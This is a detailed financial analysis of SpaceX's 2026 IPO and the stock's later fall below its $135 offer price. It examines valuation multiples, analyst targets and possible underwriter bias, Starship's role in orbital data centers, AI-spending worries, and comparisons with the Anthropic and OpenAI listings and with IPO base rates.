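Some critics blamed the fall on the IPO price rather than the supply of shares, arguing that SpaceX had never been worth $135 a share. At that price, investors were paying about 95 times its 2025 revenue, and much of the value they hoped for depended on a rocket still in testing and on data centers in space that nobody had built. Estimates of what each share was worth, or soon would be, ranged from $63 to $800.

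The valuation argument explains why the stock could fall a long way, but it explains the timing less well, because the shares had been even more expensive in June.

### The price in years of revenue

Investors often value a company without profits by its price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by a year's revenue. *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Morningstar report from the week of the listing, puts SpaceX's ratio at 94, based on a market value of $1.75 trillion. The final share count raises the market value to $1.78 trillion and the ratio to 95. The report gives IPO ratios of 22 for Meta, 18 for Amazon, 17 for Tesla, 12 for Google and 4 for Microsoft.

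| | Share price | Market value | Multiple of past year's revenue | Multiple of forecast 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135.00 | $1.78 trillion | 95 | 44 |
| Peak, 16 June | $225.64 | $2.98 trillion | 159 | 74 |
| Close, 22 July | $115.26 | $1.52 trillion | 81 | 38 |
| Close, 4 December | $132.01 | $1.78 trillion | 57 | 39 |

The first three rows use 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. The December row adds to this the year-on-year growth in the second and third quarters, which gives about $31.4 billion. Any growth in the first quarter would slightly lower all the ratios in that column. The December market value also includes roughly 0.3 billion shares that SpaceX issued to buy Cursor, so it matches the value at the IPO despite the lower share price.

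SpaceX's market value was the same on 4 December as at the offer price, but the ratio of that value to past revenue had dropped by 40%, entirely because revenue had grown. By this measure, the stock was cheaper at $132 in December than at $115 in July.

The last column changed less because investors in June already expected much of that growth. Patra and Kapadia (2026) reported in *SpaceX postQ* that analysts raised their average forecast for 2026 revenue by 14.3% to $45.9 billion after the August results, which implies an earlier average of about $40.2 billion. The table uses the lower figure for June and July and the higher one for December. Individual forecasts varied a lot. For example, Granda expected $37.5 billion, which put the offer price at 47.8 times 2026 revenue.

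Forecasts for 2027 have changed far more. In June, the investment bank KeyBanc calculated that the shares were trading at about 29 times expected 2027 sales, according to *KeyBanc Initiates Sector Weight on SpaceX, Flags 29x P/S and Starship Risk*. At that month's prices, this implies 2027 revenue of roughly $70 billion to $90 billion. Four quarters at the midpoint of SpaceX's own forecast for early 2027 would bring in $140 billion. The company's December market value is about 13 times that amount.

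A falling ratio can make a company look better than it is, though, because it treats all revenue alike. Most of SpaceX's recent growth came from renting out computing power, which requires very expensive data centers. Third-quarter capital spending was $5 billion higher than revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). A dollar of computing revenue is probably worth less to shareholders than a dollar from Starlink, which already makes a good profit.

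A high ratio doesn't prove that a stock is overpriced either. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for publishing his valuations of companies, thought SpaceX was worth less than its offer price. But in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (Damodaran, 2026) he called it "both lazy and unconvincing" to reject the stock just because of its losses or its multiple of revenue. He thought critics should instead argue about how large and profitable the businesses could become.

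### Working backwards from $135

One way to judge the $135 price is to calculate what SpaceX would have to achieve to justify it. Suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year until the end of 2035, nine and a half years after the IPO. Suppose also that SpaceX pays no dividends and issues no new shares, so the whole return has to come from the share price.

SpaceX's market value would have to grow from $1.78 trillion to $4.41 trillion. If investors in 2035 pay 25 times annual profit for the shares (a price-to-earnings ratio of 25), the company would need a profit of $176 billion. If it keeps 25 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit after tax, it would need revenue of $705 billion.

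That is 38 times its 2025 revenue. Revenue would have to grow about 35% a year for nine years from the $45.9 billion analysts expected for 2026.

In general, the revenue needed is *V* × (1 + *r*)^*t* / (*P* × *m*), where *V* is today's market value, *r* the required return, *t* the number of years, *P* the price-to-earnings ratio and *m* the profit margin. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

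| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | $705 billion |
| Profit margin of 15% | $1,175 billion |
| Profit margin of 35% | $504 billion |
| Price-to-earnings ratio of 20 | $881 billion |
| Price-to-earnings ratio of 40 | $441 billion |
| Required return of 8% | $592 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $1,076 billion |

SpaceX's margin depends heavily on which business grows. Damodaran assumes long-run operating margins of 60% for Starlink and 25% for AI. At those margins and a 25% tax rate, SpaceX would need about $390 billion of revenue to justify $135 a share if it consisted only of Starlink, and about $940 billion if it consisted only of AI.

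The assumption that SpaceX will issue no new shares is generous. Morgan Stanley expected the company to need about $84 billion of outside money a year from 2027 to 2034, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026). If SpaceX raised all of it by selling shares, and the new shareholders also wanted a 10% annual return, the revenue it would need in 2035 would rise from $705 billion to about $880 billion.

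At Morningstar, Owens and colleagues expected $178 billion of revenue in 2035 in their middle scenario, and their figures imply about $356 billion in their best one. Morgan Stanley forecast $319 billion in 2030 and $3.3 trillion in 2040, which implies about $1 trillion in 2035 at a steady growth rate. So $135 looks cheap on Morgan Stanley's forecast and expensive on Morningstar's. The simple model somewhat undervalues SpaceX if the company is still growing fast in 2035, since investors would then pay more than 25 times its profit. That is why Morningstar's best scenario could produce a value above $135 with only half the revenue the simple model requires.

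### Why estimates ran from $63 to $800

Most of the banks that sold the IPO could not publish research until 7 July because of a 25-day "quiet period" after the listing. The price targets in the next table come mainly from Evans's *SpaceX* (2026) and The Daily Upside's *Bulls Dominate Wall Street’s Analysis of SpaceX*.

| Firm or analyst | Underwriter? | Value per share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
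| Raymond James | Yes | $800 | SpaceX becomes a platform for industry, as railroads once did |
| Morgan Stanley | Yes | $300 | Revenue of $3.3 trillion in 2040 |
| Bank of America | Yes | $235 | Satellite profits help pay for AI |
| RBC | Yes | $225 | SpaceX meets its targets for computing in orbit |
| Goldman Sachs | Yes | $205 | Cash flow turns positive around the end of 2030 |
| Piper Sandler | No | $156 | 20 times 2031 operating earnings, discounted at 15% a year |
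| MoffettNathanson | No | $131 | Satellite phone service stays a niche |
| Damodaran | No | about $100 | AI revenue eventually reaches $160 billion |
| Morningstar | No | $63 | 7% chance that orbital data centers succeed on a large scale |

(Deutsche Bank, another underwriter, is missing because published accounts of its target range from $143 to $255. Evans quotes the bank's note, which gives $255.)

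These figures are not quite comparable. A bank's price target is the price its analyst expects the shares to trade at in 12 to 18 months, while Damodaran and Morningstar estimated what the shares were worth at the time. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, a share expected to trade at $156 in a year is worth about $142 today.

Adam Jonas's team at Morgan Stanley expected revenue to grow 63% a year from 2026 to 2030 and 26% a year over the following decade. About half of its $300 estimate came from AI and half from rockets and Starlink. The team also published a pessimistic case of $75 and an optimistic case of $600, a range that included most of the other estimates.

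Ken Herbert's team at RBC attributed much of SpaceX's value to AI. The team was confident that the company could meet its orbital computing targets, according to Sharecast News' *RBC Capital, Stifel and Morgan Stanley initiate coverage of SpaceX* (2026). Morningstar took almost the opposite view.

ARK Invest, the fund manager run by Cathie Wood, acted on its optimism by buying SpaceX shares. *Cathie Wood just bought the SpaceX dip again* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ARK bought about 3.3 million on the first day, for an estimated $500 million, and added about $32 million worth in late June and $7 million in early July. Benzinga reported that four ARK funds bought another $16.6 million worth on 15 July, the day the shares first fell below $135.

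ARK's published forecasts provide little support for those purchases. In July 2025 it estimated that SpaceX could be worth $2.5 trillion by 2030, with revenue of nearly $200 billion (Bose, 2025, *Cathie Wood’s Ark Investment Bets SpaceX Valuation Could Soar To $2.5 Trillion*). If that came true by the end of 2030, someone who paid $135 would earn less than 8% a year, or about 13% in ARK's best case of $3.1 trillion. But the model predated the merger with xAI and left out orbital data centers, which Wood said in May 2026 could make revenue "orders of magnitude higher", according to the Miami Herald. Much of ARK's reason for buying at $135 or more was therefore probably outside its published model.

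Piper Sandler, one of the cautious firms, was neutral on the shares. It was worried about the lock-up releases, a possible purchase of Tesla and capital needs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Its $156 target still assumed that SpaceX would become one of the most profitable companies in the world. According to Zhitongcaijing's *Piper Sandler first reviewed the three major commercial space stocks*, the bank took 20 times SpaceX's expected 2031 EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) and discounted the result by 15% a year. Over five years, that implies EBITDA of about $200 billion in 2031, more than ten times SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025.

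(The Tesla question is still open. On 3 December Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, confirmed that a committee was discussing a merger but said the companies had no agreement, according to 金融界's *美股异动* (2026).)

Morningstar's $63 is easiest to take apart. Cash from the IPO and existing cash, minus debt, come to about $6 a share. Rockets and Starlink add $40, and AI adds $16.50. The AI figure is an average over three scenarios, which give these values for the whole company:

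| Scenario | Value per share | Morningstar's probability | Probability needed for $135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moonshot": orbital data centers win a fifth of the market by 2040 | $154 | 7% | 77% |
| "MVP": they win about 4% | $70 | 50% | 23% |
| "No Go": they fail | $41 | 43% | 0% |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from "No Go" to "Moonshot" adds about $11 to Morningstar's estimate. Morningstar assigned no value to cities on Mars or chip factories on the Moon, so an investor who takes those plans seriously could justify a higher price. But at their June peak of $225.64, SpaceX shares cost almost 50% more than Morningstar thought they would be worth if the company's orbital data centers were certain to succeed.

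### The banks that sold the shares

Every underwriter's figure in the table is higher than every non-underwriter's. Stifel's $190, the lowest underwriter target, was also well above the $165 set in June by New Street Research, which was not an underwriter. Readers may suspect from this pattern that the banks were helping a client.

They had financial reasons to do so. *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* (Tully, 2026) reports that the 23 underwriters shared about $500 million in fees. Five of them, including Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, handled roughly 85% of the shares. Future fees may matter more, because Goldman expected SpaceX to need about $270 billion of debt between 2026 and 2030, and banks earn fees for arranging such borrowing. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Research Initiation*, from William Blair, another underwriter, discloses that the firm seeks business from companies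 it covers and may have a conflict of interest.

Jay Ritter, the finance professor, had a less sinister explanation for the targets. He told Tully that the analysts seemed to take the current price, add a large percentage and stay close to one another. Nine of the underwriters' targets fell between $200 and $225. Ritter thought the analysts did this because nobody knew how to value a company with such uncertain profits.

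Optimism extended beyond the underwriters. Oppenheimer, which was free to publish before the listing, began its coverage with a favorable view, according to The Star's *Oppenheimer launches Wall Street's first coverage of SpaceX with bullish outlook* (2026). Banks that liked SpaceX may also have been keener to join the IPO, which would produce the same pattern without any bias in the research.

Analysts also tend to be generous. In early July, 80% of the 21 who covered SpaceX recommended buying it, while 63% of all ratings for the 3,000 largest US companies were buy recommendations, according to Axios and The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026). About 10% recommended selling SpaceX, more than double the usual 4%.

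The 21 analysts' average target of $247 is a poor summary of their opinions because one very high target can distort it. If Raymond James was among them, the other 20 targets averaged about $219.

### Ten megawatts a launch

Starship matters so much to these estimates because orbital data centers are heavy. SpaceX would put AI chips on satellites, power them with sunlight and send the results to Earth by radio or laser. The data centers would need no land or connection to the electricity grid, but SpaceX would have to lift the chips, solar panels and cooling equipment into orbit.

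SpaceX has estimated that each satellite could provide 100 kilowatts of computing and that a Starship could eventually carry a little over 100 of them, or about 10 megawatts per launch. Musk aims to add 100 gigawatts a year by 2029, which would take about 10,000 launches a year, or 27 a day. MoffettNathanson pointed out that 100 gigawatts is more than all the data centers now operating on Earth, and doubted there would be enough raw materials, according to SatNews (2026).

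This helps explain the Bernstein forecast, reported by Redmond, of 3,543 Starship launches in 2031. Nine in ten of those launches are meant for data centers. At 10 megawatts per launch, they would add about 32 gigawatts in a year, a third of Musk's goal. Without them, the forecast would drop to about 350 launches.

Other forecasters expected far fewer. Morgan Stanley had 46 launches in 2027, 375 in 2030 and 6,019 in 2040, while Morningstar had 340 in 2035. Bernstein's figure for 2031 is more than nine times Morgan Stanley's for the year before. (Bernstein was also one of the underwriters, by Tully's account.)

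Launches also have to become much cheaper. Sending a kilogram into space costs more than $1,000, and Morgan Stanley expected that to fall to $500 by 2030 and $200 by 2035. To reach those costs, SpaceX has to recover both stages of Starship and fly them again quickly.

Some experts doubt that the data centers will work even if Starship does. Boon Ooi, a semiconductor specialist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Fortune that one gigawatt would need a square kilometer of solar panels. It would need about twice that area, because a square kilometer in orbit receives only about 1.4 gigawatts of sunlight and panels convert perhaps a third of it. Masayoshi Son, who runs the technology investor SoftBank, prefers to build on the ground because building in space would take too long and cost too much.

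Starlink also needs Starship, because its new V3 satellites are too big for any other rocket. So even the $40 a share that Morningstar assigned to the established businesses depends on Starship working and flying often.

A long delay would therefore be expensive. If the AI half of Morgan Stanley's $300 arrived two years late, it would be worth about $26 less at a 10% discount rate, before any extra costs. The aborted flight in July may have made some investors fear such a delay.

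### Why did opinion change in July?

Most of the valuation argument was public before the shares started trading. Morningstar published its $63 estimate and Damodaran his $100 estimate in early June, and the stock then rose to 67% above the offer price. Owens and colleagues at Morningstar thought the shares might climb for a time and come under pressure later as insiders sold. In his slides for *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!* (2026), Damodaran expected a jump but warned that momentum could shift quickly.

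Professional analysts didn't change their minds in July. Their average target was about $244 in mid-July, almost the same as on 7 July, although the shares had fallen 12% in between. Jonas wrote on about 24 July that investors had become more pessimistic while the fundamentals were "largely unchanged" (Basenor, *Morgan Stanley Sees SpaceX Dip as a Buy Opportunity*, 2026). Piper Sandler cut its target to $140, but only on 5 August, after the second-quarter results (Barchart, *Piper Sandler Just Cut Its Price Target on SpaceX Stock. Here's Why*, 2026). By October the average across 46 firms had slipped to $221 (Kearing, *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Stock Has Consensus Price Target of $221.44 According to Brokerages*, 2026).

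The banks' research may even have hurt the stock. On 7 July, when most of it came out, the shares fell 6.8%. Investors had already known the most exciting number, Morgan Stanley's revenue forecast for 2040, since at least 5 June, according to *SPCX IPO* (Jain, 2026). The detailed estimates of how much money SpaceX would have to raise may have been new to many of them. But index funds had finished their main purchases the evening before, which could explain the fall just as well.

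Small events may have been enough to change investors' opinion of what SpaceX was worth. In the backward model, if the 2035 market value stays at $4.41 trillion but investors want a return of 12% a year instead of 10%, the price they should pay today drops from $135 to $114, slightly below the close on 22 July. In Morningstar's scenarios, lowering the chance of "Moonshot" from 77% to 54% and raising the chance of "MVP" by the same amount produces the same drop. Nobody can measure the required return or these chances precisely, so a bad week in the market or a few skeptical articles could change investors' estimates this much.

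David Brown, a finance professor at the University of Arizona, told ABC News that the open question was whether SpaceX would make enough money to justify all this. According to Outlook Business, Matthew Maley of Miller Tabak thought the drop below $135 could strengthen the impression that speculation had driven the early rally. If so, the falling price would have made the old criticisms more persuasive.

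Such an explanation is hard to test, because a change of mood can account for almost any price. Later trading only partly supports the critics. At their lowest, $104.83, the shares were still above Damodaran's estimate and 66% above Morningstar's. They later recovered, partly because revenue grew faster than analysts had expected. So far, Jonas has been right that late July was a good time to buy, since the shares gained about 15% between 24 July and 4 December. They would still have to more than double to reach his $300.

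Damodaran wrote before the IPO that he wouldn't bet against the stock even if its price went well above his estimate. A short seller who sold at $135, believing the shares were worth only $100, would have been down 67% at the June peak, up 20% at the August closing low and down 21% on 12 October. By 4 December, the short seller would have been up 2% before costs.

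## Was the fall a judgment on AI spending more widely?

The fall was partly a judgment on AI spending more widely, since shares in chip makers and other companies that depend on that spending also fell sharply in July. But in the two weeks when SpaceX dropped below $135, its shares fell more than three times as far as chip stocks, so general doubts about AI explain less than half of that decline.

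The claim dates from 15 July, the day the shares first traded below $135, when Reuters attributed SpaceX's reversal partly to concern about debt-funded AI spending and about what Federal Reserve rate rises might do to expensive technology shares. SpaceX was exposed to doubts about AI. Starlink's segment had produced nearly all of the company's free cash flow, but PitchBook's *2026年二季度SpaceX更新* (2026) argued that anyone who bought at a valuation above $1.5 trillion, or about $115 a share, was mainly buying its AI plans.

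### What a rate rise can and can't do

Higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today, and the effect grows with the wait.

| $100 of profit due in | Value today at 8% | Value today at 9% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $92.59 | $91.74 | –0.9% |
| 5 years | $68.06 | $64.99 | –4.5% |
| 15 years | $31.52 | $27.45 | –12.9% |

SpaceX belongs near the bottom of the table because most of the profit its shareholders hope for would come in the 2030s. But the Fed usually changes rates by a quarter of a point at a time, and a quarter-point rise reduces the present value of a profit due in 15 years by only 3.4%. Even if SpaceX earned nothing until 2041, rates would have had to rise by about 3.3 points to cause its 37% fall in July.

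The news about interest rates also counts against this explanation. At the start of July, a weak jobs report sharply reduced the odds of a rate rise, according to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026). On 27 July, Treasury yields fell, though investors still thought further rate rises were possible, FXEmpire reported. SpaceX shares still fell that day. Worry about rates may have made investors less patient with distant profits, but it can't have caused much of the July decline.

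Higher interest rates would matter more later, when SpaceX has to borrow more. In October Gerut reported a forecast that SpaceX's debt would reach $350 billion in 2029. Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $3.5 billion a year.

### Was the spending really paid for with debt?

The $25 billion bond sale in June was the largest first sale of investment-grade bonds by any company, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*. SpaceX pays from 5.35% a year on the bonds due in 2031 to 6.65% on those due in 2056. Interest on all five groups of bonds totals about $1.46 billion a year.

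Bond investors were less enthusiastic than the IPO's buyers. Orders reached almost $90 billion but fell to $73 billion by the time SpaceX set the terms, Treasury & Risk (2026) reported. That was less than three times the amount on sale, compared with an average of about four times for high-grade bonds in 2026. SpaceX had to pay 1.4 percentage points more than the US government on the bonds due in 2036, and about 0.4 points more than similarly rated companies.

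The extra 0.4 points are a mild warning about the company's finances. On the full $25 billion, they would cost SpaceX $100 million a year, roughly what it spent on data centers, satellites and rockets in half a day that quarter. Lenders also have reason to be more cautious than shareholders about any ambitious company because, as the fund manager Grant Nachman pointed out, bondholders don't share in the gains if it does well.

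"Debt-funded" was also a poor description of SpaceX's spending in July, because new shareholders had supplied most of the money it was about to spend. The company planned to use $20 billion of the bond money to repay an existing loan, so the bond sale added only about $5 billion of debt. At the end of June, SpaceX had about $100 billion in cash and investments and $39.3 billion of debt and finance leases, according to XTB (2026), a Polish brokerage.

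Investors could still reasonably fear that the IPO money wouldn't last. SpaceX's free cash flow, the cash its business brings in minus its capital spending, went from a small surplus in 2023 to –$5.4 billion in 2024 and –$14.0 billion in 2025, according to StockAnalysis' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX brought in $1.05 billion from operations and spent $10.1 billion on capital projects, according to its cash flow statement. At that pace, the IPO money would have covered the gap for a little over two years. The rating agency S&P expected SpaceX to keep burning cash through 2030, and much faster in 2027.

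### A bill that investors saw only in August

SpaceX's capital spending rose to $18.4 billion in the second quarter, from $2.8 billion a year earlier, and $15.8 billion of it went to AI computing. But the company published these figures on the evening of 4 August, almost three weeks after the shares first traded below $135. Analysts had expected $13.2 billion, Gerut reported, so investors who sold in July because of AI spending were reacting to forecasts that turned out too low.

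(Melissa Otto said that AI spending was more than double the forecast, but her colleagues at S&P Global, Patra and Kapadia, put it only 47.5% above, which would mean a forecast of about $10.7 billion. Their figure is easier to square with the $13.2 billion forecast for the whole company.)

Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen told investors to expect similar capital spending in each of the next two quarters, Condon (2026) reported in *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream*. Gerut (2026) calculated in *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion* that SpaceX would spend $73.5 billion a year at the second-quarter rate, while analysts had forecast $48.7 billion. SpaceX had already spent about $48 billion by the end of September. Analysts now expected capital spending of about $70 billion for 2026 and $197 billion for 2028.

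The 14% fall on 5 August is therefore the best evidence that AI spending worried SpaceX's shareholders. But they did not object to all such spending. Capital spending rose again in the third quarter, to $19.6 billion, yet the shares gained 7.8% the day after the results, because this time the company also forecast a large increase in revenue. Investors had treated other technology companies similarly over the summer. Gerut noted that they punished Alphabet and Tesla for heavy spending but rewarded Microsoft and Amazon, which could show faster growth and long order books.

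For SpaceX, the growth came from renting computing power to other companies. It signed $14.1 billion of new cloud agreements in the second quarter, and its computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts, up from 0.4 a year earlier. The AI segment's operating loss fell by about half, from $2.47 billion in the first quarter to $1.26 billion in the second.

It is less clear how quickly the rent will pay for the data centers. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would repay the cost in less than two months, based on building costs of $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure can't be the full cost, because at that rate all 1.4 gigawatts would have cost $3.8 billion, and SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI in 2025 alone. It presumably leaves out the chips. Anthropic's payments would take more than a year to cover what SpaceX spent on AI in the second quarter.

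### SpaceX against the chip makers

If investors had simply turned against AI, SpaceX should have fallen about as much as other AI stocks. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip makers and their suppliers, is a good comparison because so much AI spending goes to chips. The index roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. According to *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026), it then fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, as investors grew concerned that the spending wouldn't continue.

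| Period | SpaceX | Chip index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 July | –5% | –12% |
| 6 to 17 July | –23% | –7% |
| 20 to 31 July | –13% | –3% |
| All of July | –37% | –21% |

(The second and third chip figures follow from the index's total losses at three dates. The Next Web has the 12% drop over two sessions, van Doorn (2026), in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*, has an 18.2% loss for the month by the 17th, and Vlastelica has the loss for the full month.)

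Chip stocks suffered more than half of their July losses in the first two sessions, when SpaceX was still far above its offer price. SpaceX fell mostly after that. If it had matched the chip index from 6 to 17 July, it would have fallen from $162 to about $151 and stayed above $135. If it had matched the index for the whole month, it would have ended July at almost exactly $135 instead of $108.37.

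So a general retreat from AI can explain a large part of the month's decline, but not the break below $135 in the middle of it. This comparison also favors the AI explanation, because chip makers were the worst-hit part of the market and SpaceX also has a large satellite business.

Single days show a loose connection between SpaceX and other AI stocks:

- On 1 July, SpaceX lost 7.8%. The chip index lost 6.3%, the memory makers Micron and Sandisk 10.6% each and the fiber optic company Corning 13.6%, while the Nasdaq-100 was down only 1.5%, according to Axios (2026).
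- On 2 July, the chip index lost about another 6%, but SpaceX rose 2.8%.
- On 7 July, chip stocks sold off again and SpaceX fell almost 7% on its first day in the Nasdaq-100, as Metrobank's *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* reported.
- On 17 July, the day after the Starship abort, SpaceX lost 5.4% and the chip index 1.6%.
- On 28 July, the chip index was down nearly 6%, according to Quartz (2026), yet SpaceX recovered from a morning drop and closed 2.6% higher.

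On 1 July, SpaceX seemed to trade like other AI stocks. On two of the other four days, its shares moved in the opposite direction from those of chip makers, and on 17 July it faced a problem specific to the company.

Investors were moving money from technology to other industries, which put pressure on SpaceX along with other technology companies. They were not selling shares in general. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, reached a record in early July, and funds that hold health care and financial companies reached records on July 28.

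The worries about chip makers and SpaceX were also slightly different. If AI companies cut their spending, Nvidia and Micron would lose sales, but SpaceX, which buys the chips, would burn less cash. The risk for SpaceX was that customers wouldn't pay enough to use the data centers it built. News of higher spending is good for chip makers and may be bad for the companies that buy from them, though doubts about the demand for AI would hurt both.

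### Did SpaceX drag down the other AI stocks?

Venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky suggested that the SpaceX IPO might have been the moment when investors began to turn away from AI stocks, Axios reported in early August. To raise the cash to buy SpaceX, they had to sell other shares, and they sold those that had gained the most that year, especially those of chip makers.

There is some evidence that investors sold other technology stocks to make room for SpaceX. More than a month before the IPO, investors at some of the largest mutual funds said they were considering such cuts, according to The Information. Individual investors sold more single stocks than they bought on each of the three days ending Wednesday 10 June, the first such streak since March 2020. Most of that selling was in chip makers and other recent AI winners, according to Vanda data reported by Webull. That Wednesday, Qualcomm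 fell 6.9%, Broadcom 5.1% and Micron 4.7%.

The theory fits professional investors less well. Hedge funds cut their positions in the biggest technology companies just before SpaceX listed, according to JPMorgan data in Quartz (2026). But the same data showed stronger demand for chip makers, whose stocks Kedrosky thought investors had sold.

The timing is a bigger difficulty, because people who wanted SpaceX shares at $135 needed the money by mid-June. Technology stocks fell sharply on 23 June, when the Nasdaq-100 was on course to lose more than $1 trillion in a day, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq 100 set to shed over $1 trillion as tech selloff deepens* (2026). But the chip index ended June with its gain for the year largely intact, and its worst losses came in July. By then investors were also selling SpaceX, so they can't have been selling chip stocks to buy more of it.

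The IPO took about $86 billion in cash out of the stock market, but later trading in SpaceX shares took out none. When someone sold Micron shares to buy SpaceX shares on the exchange, the seller of the SpaceX shares received the money and could have bought Micron shares with it. SpaceX also planned to spend much of the $86 billion on AI hardware, so chip makers would receive part of it.

Kedrosky may well be right that enthusiasm for AI stocks peaked in June. There is little evidence that SpaceX caused the turn, apart from a few days of selling by small investors before the listing.

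### Anthropic went ahead

By early August, Axios was reporting that SpaceX's debut was increasingly a cautionary tale for Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to go public. Kedrosky expected "the exact same phenomenon" to happen twice more if both companies also sold only a small part of their shares.

Anthropic listed on 19 November at a price above its planned range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Before the banks bought extra shares, the sale came to $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX on the same basis (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the extra shares brought the total to $93.5 billion. That passed SpaceX's equivalent total of $86.2 billion and made the IPO the largest ever.

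| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Market value at offer price | $1.78 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Value of shares sold | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Portion of company sold | 4.9% | about 6% |
| Opening trade | $150 (+11%) | $111.50 (+34%) |
| First close | $160.95 (+19%) | $97.17 (+17%) |

The fall in SpaceX's shares evidently hadn't put investors off large AI listings. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares at the same $83 price in a separate private deal with seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

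Anthropic's float was also small, but the company let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Most of SpaceX's employees had to wait almost eight weeks. The extra supply from Anthropic's staff didn't prevent a brief spike. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and fell back to near $97 within about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed 13% below their opening price.

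Kedrosky also predicted that the listing would hurt AI stocks, and the market's fall that day is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% and that the main US indexes reached seven-month lows because of worries about AI. But US stocks had been weakening since October, and one bad day can't show that investors were selling other shares to buy Anthropic.

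Anthropic's successful fundraising directly benefited SpaceX, which it owed up to $15 billion a year in rent. Anthropic had lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge. Its IPO and the private deal raised about $118 billion before fees, enough to pay that rent for almost eight years. The money makes the payments more secure but doesn't guarantee them, because Anthropic can still end the contract on 90 days' notice.

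### OpenAI is still waiting

OpenAI began to hesitate about its own IPO before SpaceX fell below $135. On 25 June, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might delay the offering until 2027 because technology stocks were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). SpaceX's 16% drop on 22 June was part of that volatility, but its shares were still trading above $150. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported on 29 June that chief executive Sam Altman was also holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

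In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't rush to go public. Concern about the safety of AI was also growing by then, as *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) described. SpaceX's shares had been back above $135 for most of the previous month, so their July fall was no longer much of a reason for delay.

As of 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. About two weeks before the report, Altman told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded the supply.

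## How unusual is it for a large IPO to fall below its offer price?

It is common. About one in six US IPOs since 1980 closed below the offer price on the first day, and more than half were at or below it three years later. SpaceX's shares took 23 sessions to close below $135. Their lowest close was 20% below that price, and they closed above it again 25 days after first closing below it. Facebook's shares lost more than half their value after its 2012 IPO and took over a year to recover.

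### The first day

*Initial Public Offerings: Underpricing* (2026), by the finance professor Jay Ritter, provides statistics on 9,343 US IPOs from 1980 to 2025. It excludes banks, investment funds, IPOs priced below $5 a share, and foreign companies that list through depositary receipts, such as Alibaba.

On average, the shares closed their first day 19.0% above the offer price, nearly the same as SpaceX's 19.2%. But a few very large gains pulled up that average, and the median gain was only 7.0%. Large companies also tend to rise less on their first day. Those with annual sales of at least $500 million that went public between 2001 and 2025 had an average first-day gain of 13.3%, which is lower than SpaceX's.

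In the whole sample, 16.5% of IPOs closed below the offer price on the first day and another 13.0% closed exactly at it. Since 2001, 23.9% have closed below the offer price and 5.5% exactly at it.

### One month to one year

Ritter's tables don't give the share of IPOs trading below their offer price after one, six or twelve months, but others have looked at smaller groups. Finder's *The hot IPOs that burnt their investors* covers 24 much-hyped British and American listings. Mercer Advisors' *Is the decline in SpaceX’s stock unusual compared to other large IPOs?* uses the ten largest IPOs of recent years. Keith Lerner of the US bank Truist studied 30 major technology IPOs, according to the Miami Herald's *Major tech IPOs fetch mixed results*. The Motley Fool's *The biggest IPOs ever. And where Anthropic could land* covers ten of the largest IPOs before SpaceX's, but leaves out Alibaba's,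 which was bigger than most of those ten.

| Sample | Time since the IPO | IPOs showing a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | 1 month | 19 of 24 |
| Mercer Advisors | 6 months | 8 of 10 |
| Finder | 12 months | 14 of 20 |
| Truist | 12 months | 17 of 30 |
| The Motley Fool | 12 months | 5 of 10 |

These counts probably overstate the risk for an ordinary IPO. Most of the companies were famous before they listed, and some of the counts may start from the first day's close, which makes a loss more likely. The Motley Fool measured from the offer price and found the fewest losers. In Ritter's data, 29.5% of IPOs were at or below the offer price after one day and 55.1% after three years, so the figure for typical US IPOs after six or twelve months is probably in between.

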